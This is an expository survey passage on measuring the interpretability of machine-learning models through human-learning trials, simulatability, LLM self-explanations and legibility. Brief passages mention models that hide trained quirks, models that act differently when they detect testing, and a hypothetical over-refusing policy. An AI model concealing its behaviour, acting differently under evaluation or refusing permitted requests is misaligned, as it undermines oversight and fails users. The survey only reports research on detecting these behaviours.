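Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, use a ratio instead of a difference. They start with a "target model", which can be a person or a simple computer model, and measure its error rate on a task before and after it receives some information. A procedure for supplying information is δ-interpretable if

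error after ≤ δ × error before

The closer δ is to zero, the more interpretable the procedure. These invented results show how the two measures differ:

| Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with it | Explanatory effect | δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 80% | +0.20 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 95% | +0.05 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 75% | −0.05 | 1.25 |

In the first two rows, the explanation halves the errors, so δ is the same, but it prevents 20 mistakes per 100 cases in the first row and only 5 in the second. A bank that pays for every mistake would care more about the difference in error rates. The ratio is more useful for comparing explanations on tasks of unequal difficulty.

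Dhurandhar's team defines a second number, γ, for robustness. Suppose officers' error rate is 10 percentage points higher for applicants from an unfamiliar region than for ordinary applicants. If the explanation cuts this gap to 8 points, γ is 0.8.

Their one worked example with a human target involves an engineer at a semiconductor factory. The researchers trained a list of at most four rules on data from 8,926 wafers and showed it to the engineer, who noticed a problem with some gas flows and fixed it. The share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%, so the share outside it fell from 20% to 19%, and δ = 19/20 = 0.95. This is weak evidence about the rule list's effect, because something else in the factory could have changed at the same time. It also doesn't meet Michie's criterion, because nobody measured how well an engineer performed after studying the same data without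 the rules.

In another example, the target is a linear model that predicts patients' health costs from 32 groups of diagnoses. Earlier researchers added 19 variables, selected from the 264 finer categories of a more complex model, which reduced the error from 103.64% of average spending to 95.83%. That gives a δ of 0.925 without any person taking part. In *TIP*, a longer version of the paper, Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017) defend such cases by arguing that people can interpret the simple model directly, so improving it can contribute to their understanding. This assumes that a simple form is enough for people to understand a model, which a human trial would have to establish.

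*TIP* compares the procedure to a teacher and the target to a student, whom a parent tests before and after the lesson. If the student gets worse, δ is above 1, and the paper calls the teacher "interpretable but bad". This label doesn't fit the scale very well, because a teacher whose lesson changes nothing has a δ of 1 and so counts as *more* interpretable than one whose lesson the student absorbed and was misled by. It is clearer to call the misleading lesson harmful, as Ai and colleagues would.

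### The fictitious chemistry experiment

Muggleton and colleagues ran the first trial of the ultra-strong criterion in December 2016 and reported it as the second experiment in their 2018 article. The participants, 43 cognitive science undergraduates at Osnabrück with a good background in Prolog, imagined working in a chemistry laboratory with substances called aa, ab and so on. They had 21 observations, such as `q1(ab,ac)`, which means that reaction q1 starts from ab and produces ac. They also had test results for ten pairs of substances, five exothermic (releasing energy) and five not.

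A pair was exothermic if exactly two consecutive reactions led from the first substance to the second. For example, reaction q2 leads from ac to ag and q1 leads from ag to an, so ac and an are an exothermic pair. The negative examples rule out some obvious alternatives, since ad and ai are only one reaction apart, ab and aq are three apart, and an to ac runs backwards. An inductive logic programming system called Metagol learned the relation as four rules, one for each combination of q1 and q2. These rules are the same as the grandparent program, with q1 in place of "father" and q2 in place of "mother".

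The researchers randomly assigned 22 students to look for the rule themselves. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and one was correct. All 22 then answered seven questions about new pairs, saw Metagol's rules, and answered seven more questions of the same kind. The other 21 students first did an unrelated task, to even out the time and effort between the groups, then saw the rules and took the test.

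| Group | Mean score before seeing the rules | Mean score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looked for the rule first (21 students) | 1.76 out of 7 | 5.24 out of 7 |
| Saw the rules at once (21 students) | – | 4.33 out of 7 |

The first row leaves out the student who found the rule and got full marks on both tests. Including that student would raise the two means only slightly, to 2.00 and 5.32.

The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 is statistically significant (p < 0.001). The same students took both tests, so differences in ability between students can't explain the rise. But by the second test they had practised on seven similar questions and spent longer with the material, and either could have raised their scores.

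Comparing the second group's 4.33 with the first group's 1.76 avoids the practice problem, because both groups were taking the test for the first time. The formula for explanatory effect also uses this comparison, which gives (4.33 − 1.76) / 7 = +0.37, against +0.50 for the before-and-after comparison. The gap between the groups is about 3.7 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

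Comparing 5.24 with 4.33 tests whether students had to struggle with the examples before the rules could help them. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.119), and the researchers had predicted no difference. But with 21 students in each group, the data are also compatible with a two-question advantage for those who struggled first.

The score of 1.76 is well below the three out of seven that random guessing would average on this test, which had the same structure as the earlier family test. Students who hadn't found the rule must often have chosen "don't know" or given systematically wrong answers. If the rules made them more willing to guess, some of the gain came from confidence rather than comprehension. But both later scores are above three, so guessing is unlikely to account for all of the gain.

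None of these comparisons controls for the kind of help. The rules contain the answer to the problem that the students had failed to solve, so it isn't surprising that they helped. A student who read the sentence "look for two reactions in a row" might have done just as well or better, but no group got such a sentence. The experiment therefore shows that people can use a rule they couldn't find, which is what Michie asked for. It gives no reason to prefer Metagol's rules to another way of communicating the same thing.

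### Explanations that made players worse

Ai and colleagues next tested whether a correct explanation could make people perform worse. They first used noughts and crosses, with undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, and found no consistent effect. They suspected that the adults knew the game too well to improve and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

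They then disguised the game as the Island Game, which has three islands with three territories each. Each territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but players are less likely to recognise the game.

A learning system called MIPlain produced a strategy for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. Participants answered 15 questions about which move to make, trained on nine positions, and then answered 15 more questions, which were rotated or mirrored versions of the first 15. During training, everyone learned which of two moves was right. Half also got text and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules, that explained why.

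The main analysis covered 58 of 90 Mechanical Turk workers, 29 in each group. The researchers left out people whose first scores were unusually high or low. In the table, a "pair" means two of the three territories needed for a win, with the third still free.

| Position | The learned strategy, roughly | Effect of the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win in one move | Make the move that wins | No observable difference |
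| Win in two moves | Make two pairs at once and leave the opponent with none | Better than self-study (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, then reach a position that wins in two | Performance fell after the explanation (p = 0.005) |

The explanations were accurate in all three cases, so a bank can't assume that a correct explanation is harmless. The benefit for two-move wins is less certain, since only one sample showed it and three earlier trials had found no consistent effect. A small student sample didn't confirm it, but only two of the nine students in that analysis were in the self-study group.

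Playing better also didn't mean that people could explain their moves. A separate set of Mechanical Turk workers wrote explanations of their moves, which the researchers graded on the 0-to-4 scale described earlier. For two-move wins, only 2 of 37 answers from the group given explanations reached level 3, compared with 1 of 33 from the self-study group.

Ai and colleagues account for the results with what they call a cognitive window, which has two limits. The first is on how much people can learn. They treat a learner as someone searching through possible sets of rules and estimate the number of possibilities as

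mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

where n is the number of rules, m is the number of templates that a rule can follow, p is the number of basic concepts, and j is the maximum number of conditions in a rule. In the Island Game m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so every extra rule multiplies the possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two rules give 1,024 possibilities and four give about a million. The strategy for three-move wins has seven rules, which gives about 34 billion. The researchers suggest that people learned only part of this strategy and played worse for it.

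The second limit is that an explanation won't help if applying it takes as much effort as solving the problem from the basic rules. The explanation for a one-move win only describes what players would have done anyway, but with a two-move win they can count pairs instead of thinking through the opponent's replies.

This account fits the three results, but it was partly based on them. The researchers set the learning limit at two rules for the Mechanical Turk workers and four for the students because few written answers about three-move wins went further. They then used these limits to explain why the three-move explanation did harm. A stronger test would be to estimate the limit from one task and use it to predict which explanations will fail in another.

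### Teaching order and sorting fruit

The 2023 study by Ai and colleagues varied both the explanations and the order of the lessons. Participants arranged fruit by weight using a balance scale that compared two pieces at a time. One lesson covered merging, or combining two rows already in order by repeatedly taking the lighter of the two front pieces. The other covered sorting a row from scratch. Repeated merging is an efficient way to sort, so learning it first might help with sorting.

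Half the participants learned merging first and half learned sorting first. Within each half, some got explanations of merging based on machine-learned rules and some didn't. The researchers recruited 124 people and analysed the 79 whose results on a reasoning test were close to average, about 20 in each of the four groups.

They scored each answer by the rank correlation between its order and the correct one. A perfect order scores 1. If someone sorts six pieces correctly except for putting the heaviest piece in third place, the score is 0.657. An order that runs mostly backwards gets half credit, since the person may have forgotten which end to start from.

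People who learned merging first did better on the final sorting test (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either merging or sorting. Ai and colleagues had predicted that they wouldn't help with merging, because the learned rule was no easier to apply than the task itself, but had expected explaining merging to improve sorting.

Recent practice could also explain some of the advantage of learning merging first. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned merging first had only just practised sorting, while the others had the merging lesson in between.

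The researchers also compared each person's weighings with those of standard sorting algorithms, and report that explanations helped people adapt their strategies. But among people who learned merging first, the use of something like merge sort increased more without explanations (from 2.5% of attempts in training to 10% in the test) than with them (from none to 2.5%). The largest increase among those with explanations was in a method resembling quick sort, which splits the items around one chosen item. Its use rose from 17.5% to 23.8%.

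### Explanations written with language models

In these earlier trials, researchers turned the learned rules into lessons by hand, which requires an expert for each new subject. The 2025 trial by Ai and colleagues tested whether language models could do this instead. An inductive logic programming system learned a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. Two language models trained on code then described the learned programs in plain English, and a third model combined their descriptions into an explanation. Three models scored the explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. Human experts checked the top-scoring quarter and chose one explanation for each of three lessons.

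Each circuit has one faulty gate, and the participant chooses the first place to test. The best test splits the possible faulty gates as evenly as possible. With eight gates, a four-four split yields 1 bit of information whatever the result. A two-six split yields 0.81 bits on average, and a one-seven split yields 0.54. The researchers scored each choice by the information it yields, scaled so that the best available test always earned 1.

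The researchers recruited 150 participants online and excluded six who averaged more than two minutes per question. Of the 144 who remained, 40 studied without explanations, 62 got explanations from the language models, and 42 got short ones written by experts. After the lessons, everyone answered five questions about circuits, five about finding a blockage in water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The pipe and list questions tested whether people could transfer the strategy.

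The three groups did not differ significantly in any subject (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for water pipes and 0.41 for lists). The researchers had registered this analysis in advance, and it gave no evidence that the language models' explanations helped.

They then looked for effects in subgroups, dividing participants by their score on the first question into 56 stronger starters and 88 weaker ones. Among the stronger starters, people with expert-written explanations did about one standard deviation better on circuits than those who studied alone (p = 0.046). The expert-explanation group also did better than people with the language models' explanations (p = 0.038), who did no better than the self-study group.

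This result justifies another trial but is too weak to act on. One question is a poor measure of ability. According to the paper, all 15 questions also came after the lessons, so the lesson may have already helped some of the "stronger starters". In the other two subjects, the benefit appeared only after more subdivision, among slow readers for lists and among quick readers on the harder questions for water pipes. The water pipes result is odd if people need to read an explanation carefully to benefit from it.

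### AI judges and human learners

The AI judges rated the language models' explanations much higher than the trial justified. They scored them above the handwritten templates from the earlier game and sorting studies, which they thought lacked enough context and depth. Those templates included the Island Game explanation that had helped people win in two moves. In the reported comparison, the judges didn't rate the two sets of circuit explanations against each other, because they used the experts' versions as reference answers. Still, a bank relying on the ratings would have expected the new explanations to teach people something, but they produced no measurable learning.

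In their 2025 paper, Ai and colleagues suggest that the problem was length. The experts' text for the third lesson has 38 words. It tells readers to note the sizes of the two groups each possible test would create, then choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The chosen language-model text gives the same advice in more than 300 words and introduces four named tools, including a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder". The judges' criteria rewarded detail and did not penalise these additions.

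Errors in the explanations may also have contributed. The judges gave scores of 8, 6 and 9 to one explanation that was wrong for circuits with branches, though the experts kept it out of the trial. One explanation used in the trial also looks wrong if read literally. It says that a gate with power both from the test point and from elsewhere could still be faulty after a successful test. But under the trial's rules, if the bulb lights up when someone supplies power at the test point, the fault must lie before that point, so every gate after it works.

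These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well write better lessons. Researchers would still need to check the ratings against human results, because a judge that gives high ratings to thorough explanations could keep doing so even when they become too long to help.

### Model, explanation and lesson in one number

The ultra-strong criterion is a useful test because explanations can fail it, and several have. It also avoids asking people whether they feel they understand. Its weakness is that it combines the effects of the model, the explanation, the lesson and people's prior knowledge in a single score.

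Suppose the bank's model predicts repayment correctly for 70% of applicants, and officers who read old files manage 75%. Officers who learn the model's rules and apply them perfectly will score 70%, so the explanatory effect is −0.05 even though they fully understood the rules. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that their prediction holds only if the machine learning is effective. The effect is zero when an excellent explanation covers something everyone already knows, as may have happened with the adults playing noughts and crosses.

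A positive effect doesn't establish faithfulness either. The bank's network might rely on postcodes and never use missed payments, while the explanation gives the officers a sensible tip about missed payments. The tip may improve their judgements even though it is a false account of how the network works.

The bank can separate some of these causes by marking the same answers against both what borrowers did and what the model predicted. If officers agree with the model 95% of the time and still do no better than their colleagues, they have little to learn from the model. If they agree with it only 60% of the time, the problem is more likely to be the explanation or the lesson. The bank would have to teach the same explanation in more than one way to tell which.

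Even a clear result applies only to the task and the people in the trial. In the Island Game, the same explanations helped with one kind of position and hurt performance with another, and the analysis covered only players of medium ability. Participants took their tests in the same session as the lessons, so the bank can't infer from the results what its officers would remember a month later. If retraining the model changes the rules and their explanation, the bank will need new officers for the next trial, because the first group will already have learned the old rules.

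## Testing whether people can predict what a model will do

The bank could also ignore who repaid and ask its officers only what the model will decide about each applicant. An officer who predicts these decisions correctly for new applicants knows how the model behaves, including where it goes wrong. Researchers call this property simulatability, and many take the term from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016).

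### Lipton's critique and three kinds of transparency

Lipton noticed that papers often called models interpretable without defining the word. The literature suggested that the word was ill-defined, which gave such claims a "quasi-scientific character". Some researchers wanted interpretability so that people could trust a model, others to find causes in data, and others to check that decisions were fair.

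Lipton thinks these aims have a common origin. People ask for an interpretation when the score that a model was trained to maximise leaves out something they care about. One model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. This matched the records, because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have given those patients less of the treatment that had kept them alive.

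Explanations added afterwards can be useful without revealing how a model works. Lipton keeps the word transparency for understanding the mechanism, and divides it into three kinds:

- Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to reach the output.
- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
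- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

Only simulatability comes with a procedure for testing people. Researchers establish algorithmic transparency by proof. Decomposability depends on whether a model's parts seem intuitive, and intuitions about parts can mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

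Even the procedure for simulatability is incomplete, because Lipton doesn't say how long "reasonable time" is. He suggests only that the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude, and three orders of magnitude is the difference between a minute and about two working days. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that no specific protocol exists, and instead uses multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. Some researchers still don't test people. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines simulatability much as Lipton does, but uses depth as a proxy for it, limiting the depth of ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable.

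### Predicting a model that is wrong

A prediction test resembles the comprehensibility score, which measures how well people's answers match the program they studied. The two tests have the same correct answers if the officers study the complete model, but not if they study only a description of it.

Suppose the bank gives its officers a short set of rules describing its neural network, under which applicants who recently missed a payment are refused. In a test of ten applications, the network's decisions match the rules in eight. In the other two, it approves applicants who missed payments, because they live in a favoured postcode. Both later fail to repay. One officer applies the rules to all ten. Another has watched the network for a year and knows that it is more likely to approve applicants from that part of town.

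| | Marked against the rules | Marked against the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer who applies the rules | 10 out of 10 | 8 out of 10 |
| Officer who knows the network's habits | 8 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |

The first officer was right about the two bad loans, but a prediction test counts both answers as mistakes because the task is to predict the network's output, even when that output is wrong.

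If the network is right about 87% of applicants, an officer who is an excellent judge of borrowers could predict up to 87% of its decisions without knowing anything about the network. The bank can prevent this by testing officers on equal numbers of cases that the network gets right and wrong. An officer who always knows the true answer would then score only 50%.

### Forward prediction, altered inputs and the gain

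The test has two main versions. In forward prediction, people see a new input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual prediction, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an altered input. For example, an officer might learn that the network refused an applicant, then predict whether it would still refuse them if they had half as much debt. This is the narrower sense of intelligibility that Markus and colleagues describe.

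Researchers can run either version with and without an explanation and compare the results:

Gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

This test uses the same subtraction as the explanatory effect, but the correct answers are the model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual steps. The predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, then sees them again with the explanation added.

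A gain is harder to achieve when people already predict well, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide it by the largest gain possible:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, the gain is 10 percentage points and the normalised gain is 0.10 / 0.40 = 25%, meaning the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors. The normalised gain equals 1 − δ, where δ is Dhurandhar and colleagues' ratio of the error rate after the explanation to the error rate before it.

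An explanation can inflate the gain by revealing the answer, which researchers call leakage. Suppose officers see an application and a letter that begins "We refused this application because of high debts", and must then predict the decision on that application. They will all get it right, but they would do just as well with a note containing only the word "refused".

Leakage can also be less obvious. LIME, a popular method, explains a single output by fitting a small weighted sum to the model's behaviour on similar inputs. Its display usually includes a predicted probability, which nearly reveals the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, name three earlier studies that asked people to predict the model's outputs on the same cases that the explanations covered. To prevent leakage, researchers can explain some cases and test people on others, or alter an input after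 explaining it and test people on the altered version.

### People predicting apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people who could predict what a model would do also made better use of it. They ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The experiments used apartments on New York's Upper West Side, and participants saw eight facts about each one, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms.

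Both models were weighted sums, but one used only floor area and bathrooms, while the other used all eight facts. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw the model as a black box. For all but one of the test apartments, both models gave the same rounded price, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then took a test with twelve more. For each test apartment, participants who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the actual sale price. The researchers measured the error in each guess as its distance from the model's prediction. If someone guessed $1.0 million and the model predicted $1.2 million, the error was $200,000.

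Showing people the model's weights helped them predict what it would do when it was small, but made prediction harder when it was larger. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights made the smallest errors (p < 0.001). People who saw all eight weights of the larger model made the largest errors, larger than those of people who saw no weights.

Being better at predicting the model didn't lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5). Both groups would have made better estimates by copying the model.

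The last test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. With these weights, it would price a 726-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms $638,000 higher than a 788-square-foot apartment with one. People who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people with a black box did (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

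Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the strange layout. People shown a black box seem to have assumed the model would allow for the layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price than it did. Their own estimates of the sale price stayed near that low guess, which made them more accurate. For this apartment, being worse at predicting the model may have helped people resist its mistake.

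The two later experiments partly separate these causes. In the third, people priced all the apartments themselves before they saw a model, and the groups who saw weights no longer did worse on the odd apartments. In the fourth, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices, even though nobody had to guess its prediction first, so such guesses can't be the whole cause. When a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly.

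These participants were lay people working with one kind of model, so loan officers might behave differently. Still, the bank shouldn't assume that the officers who best predict what its network will do will also catch its mistakes. A warning on unusual applications might help more than a list of weights.

### Five explanation methods compared

Hase and Bansal used the gain to compare methods for explaining neural networks. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The 32 participants, all undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, gave more than 2,100 answers.

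Besides LIME, the researchers tested three other methods. Anchor gives a rule under which the output almost always stays the same. The prototype method shows the most similar known case, and the decision-boundary method changes the input step by step until the output flips. The researchers also tested a composite explanation that combined all four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same cases again. The model was wrong in half of the cases. In the counterfactual test, half of the altered inputs got the same output as the original, so a student who always repeated the original output would be right only half the time.

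The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first pair of columns divides the answers by subject, and the second pair the same answers by type of test.

| | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
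| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant (p = 0.014 for LIME and p = 0.032 for prototypes), and even these are uncertain. With twenty comparisons, about one would pass the usual threshold by chance if none of the methods worked. Students also saw the same cases twice, and no group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for some of the improvement. But the margins of error were around ten points, so the test could also have missed a useful effect.

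One film review shows how an explanation can fail. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It classified an altered version, which began "A teary film" and had two other words changed, as negative. Anchor's explanation of the original was the word "bittersweet". From this, students could learn that the word kept the output positive, but not what would happen without it. After students had seen explanations, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct.

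Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions.

### Language models' explanations of their own answers

A language model can explain its own answer, and the explanation often implies how it would answer other questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models' answers match such expectations.

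In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there rarely eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

Chen and colleagues had language models write ten related questions for each explanation. Three people judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and the researchers dropped the questions for which it didn't. They then computed two scores:

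- Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the implied answer matches the model's actual answer. If an explanation implies answers to six questions and five match, its precision is 5/6, or 83%.
- Generality is one minus the average similarity between the remaining questions. "Humans do not consume meat" has higher generality than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it has implications for more varied questions.

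On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Precision was similar whether the model wrote its reasoning before or after its answer, and it had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation.

Random guesses would match half of the answers, and a precision of about 80% means that about one in five predictions was still wrong. The study had no condition without explanations, so these figures don't show how much the explanations helped. A reader who knew the correct answers could have predicted many of GPT-4's answers without an explanation.

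In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance in a study this small. Participants' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

People did best when an explanation contained a criterion they could apply to the new question. Persuasive details could mislead them. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would classify police officers as dangerous.

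### Results for newer models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but used other AI models rather than people as the predictors. The tested models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers made 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, employees who quit and moral dilemmas. For most subjects, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two facts. Taking both cases from the datasets avoids the impossible patients that arbitrary edits can produce.

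Every model's explanations improved predictions. Averaged over five predictors, the gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain from 11% to 36.5%. The normalised gain varied widely by subject, averaging 43% on a diabetes dataset and 6% on the moral dilemmas.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It drove on, and its explanation was based on a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

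Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The normalised gain fell slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But about nine-tenths of the GPT-5 family's gain remained when another model supplied the explanations, so most of the benefit didn't depend on such knowledge.

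Explanations may help less when the behaviour is more unusual. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to prompts, mostly from real conversations, and then edited the prompts to find the causes. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, misdescribed the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30.

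They used such edits to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether an edit would change a behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with one tool. None of the tools improved its predictions, and the results were similar when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools' output often included both the cause and the behaviour, but very rarely the causal link between them. For one tool, the output included this link in only 0.6% of the cases with a real effect.

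All three tools had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide a particular quirk. Such training may leave unusual traces that a tool can detect. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which the predictor can already see.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write better explanations of their own behaviour. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. In a separate test, they found no sign of special self-knowledge. A second model, trained on the same data about the first, predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model predicted itself. This result doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, who compared written explanations, while this test compared yes-or-no predictions.

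### Predicting from familiarity

The officer who knew that the network was lenient towards one part of town predicted its output perfectly without knowing how it worked. Sokol and Flach describe a similar difference between functional and structural understanding. Someone with a functional understanding of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb, while someone with a structural understanding knows that the switch closes a circuit and can apply this knowledge to other circuits.

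A tester can make familiarity less useful by choosing cases unlike those people have seen. If the bank starts lending in a new region, knowing the old region's postcodes won't help an officer predict the network's decisions, but knowing how the network uses postcodes might. The gain formula also removes some of the effect of familiarity, because people bring the same experience to both halves of the test. But the gain measures what the explanation added, so it can't show how well an officer understood the network beforehand.

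### Models too large to simulate

Under Lipton's strict definition, a person must be able to do the model's calculations, so any kind of model can be too large to qualify. Lipton concludes that linear models, rules and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since a compact neural network may be easier to follow than an unwieldy list of rules.

The definition also does not specify whether the limit applies to the whole model or to a single output. In a balanced decision tree with about a million leaves, it takes only 20 questions to reach any leaf. An officer could therefore work out a decision in a few minutes without understanding the tree as a whole.

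Nobody could work through a large language model's calculations by hand in any reasonable time. Prediction tests let people guess instead, so a good score shows only that they have picked up some regularities in the model's outputs. Perfect prediction may also be impossible. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs for the same input.

Mayne and colleagues estimated how much randomness in a model's answers limits prediction by imagining a predictor that always knows the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, that predictor would reach a normalised gain of 77.8%, while the real predictors reached 35.6%. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the real predictors' shortfall from 100%. Because even the imagined predictor would not reach 100%, a bank testing such a model should set its pass mark lower than that.

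Anyone with access to the model could also run it instead of predicting its output. Karvonen and colleagues concede this, but defend their test as practice for harder questions that nobody can settle by editing a prompt, such as whether a model behaved well because it detected signs that it was being tested. An applicant rejected by a bank's network can't run it, so the ability to predict its decisions is useful in itself. For example, the applicant may want to know whether paying off a debt would change the decision.

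### AI models in place of human predictors

Because human predictions are slow and expensive to collect, many studies use AI models instead. Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could replace people in this role. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other (0.486 versus 0.504, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On a second task, choosing the better of two replies, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other, but agreement was low in both cases.

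Hong and Roth got a less encouraging result, with their AI judge matching people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker AI judge and 15 for a stronger one, compared with two for people. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since the AI results cover more models and questions, and the AI judges could apparently decline to guess. The two studies also set different tasks, since Chen and colleagues asked what an explanation implied, while Hong and Roth asked people what the model would answer.

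Using an AI predictor also changes what counts as a good explanation. A complete list of 2,000 weights would be excellent for a predictor that can do the arithmetic instantly, but nearly useless to a loan officer. The gain measures how much information the explanation contains for the AI predictor, which is closer to faithfulness than to human understanding.

The choice of predictor matters even more when researchers use the score for training. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes rewarding a language model for explanations that help an outside judge predict its behaviour. Its example is a model that reports refusing prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". The policy would be poor, but an accurate report of it would let people see where the model refuses too much or too little. If the judge is another AI model, training could favour explanations that only an AI model can use.

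The bank could still save time by using an AI predictor to discard draft letters that don't help it predict the network, and testing only the rest on applicants. Some of the remaining letters may not help applicants, and the bank would lose any letter that helps applicants but not the AI predictor.

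## Legibility: whether an observer can follow behaviour or reasoning

Roboticists call a robot arm's motion legible when someone working beside the arm can easily tell, early in the movement, what it is reaching for. The observer works this out while watching, whereas loan officers in a prediction test commit to an answer before they see the model's decision. The roboticists' definition is more exact than most in explainable AI. Researchers who study language models have since borrowed the word for the reasoning that these models write out, but they agree less about what it means.

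### Legible and predictable motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that people tend to run together. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the longer account:

- Legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently.
- Predictable motion matches what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal.

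Handwriting illustrates the difference between legible and predictable behaviour. People make some effort to write legibly when somebody else has to read the result, but in a diary they write predictably, in their usual scrawl.

In terms of probability, legible motion makes P(goal | motion) as high as possible, and predictable motion does the same for P(motion | goal). Both depend on what the observer considers efficient. Dragan and Srinivasa represent this by a cost, C, which could simply be the length of the path:

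Predictability = exp(−C)

Legibility = average of P(true goal | path so far), with early moments counting more

The observer judges each goal by how much closer the motion has brought the robot to it. If all the goals were equally likely at the start,

P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(lowest cost from the start − lowest cost from here)

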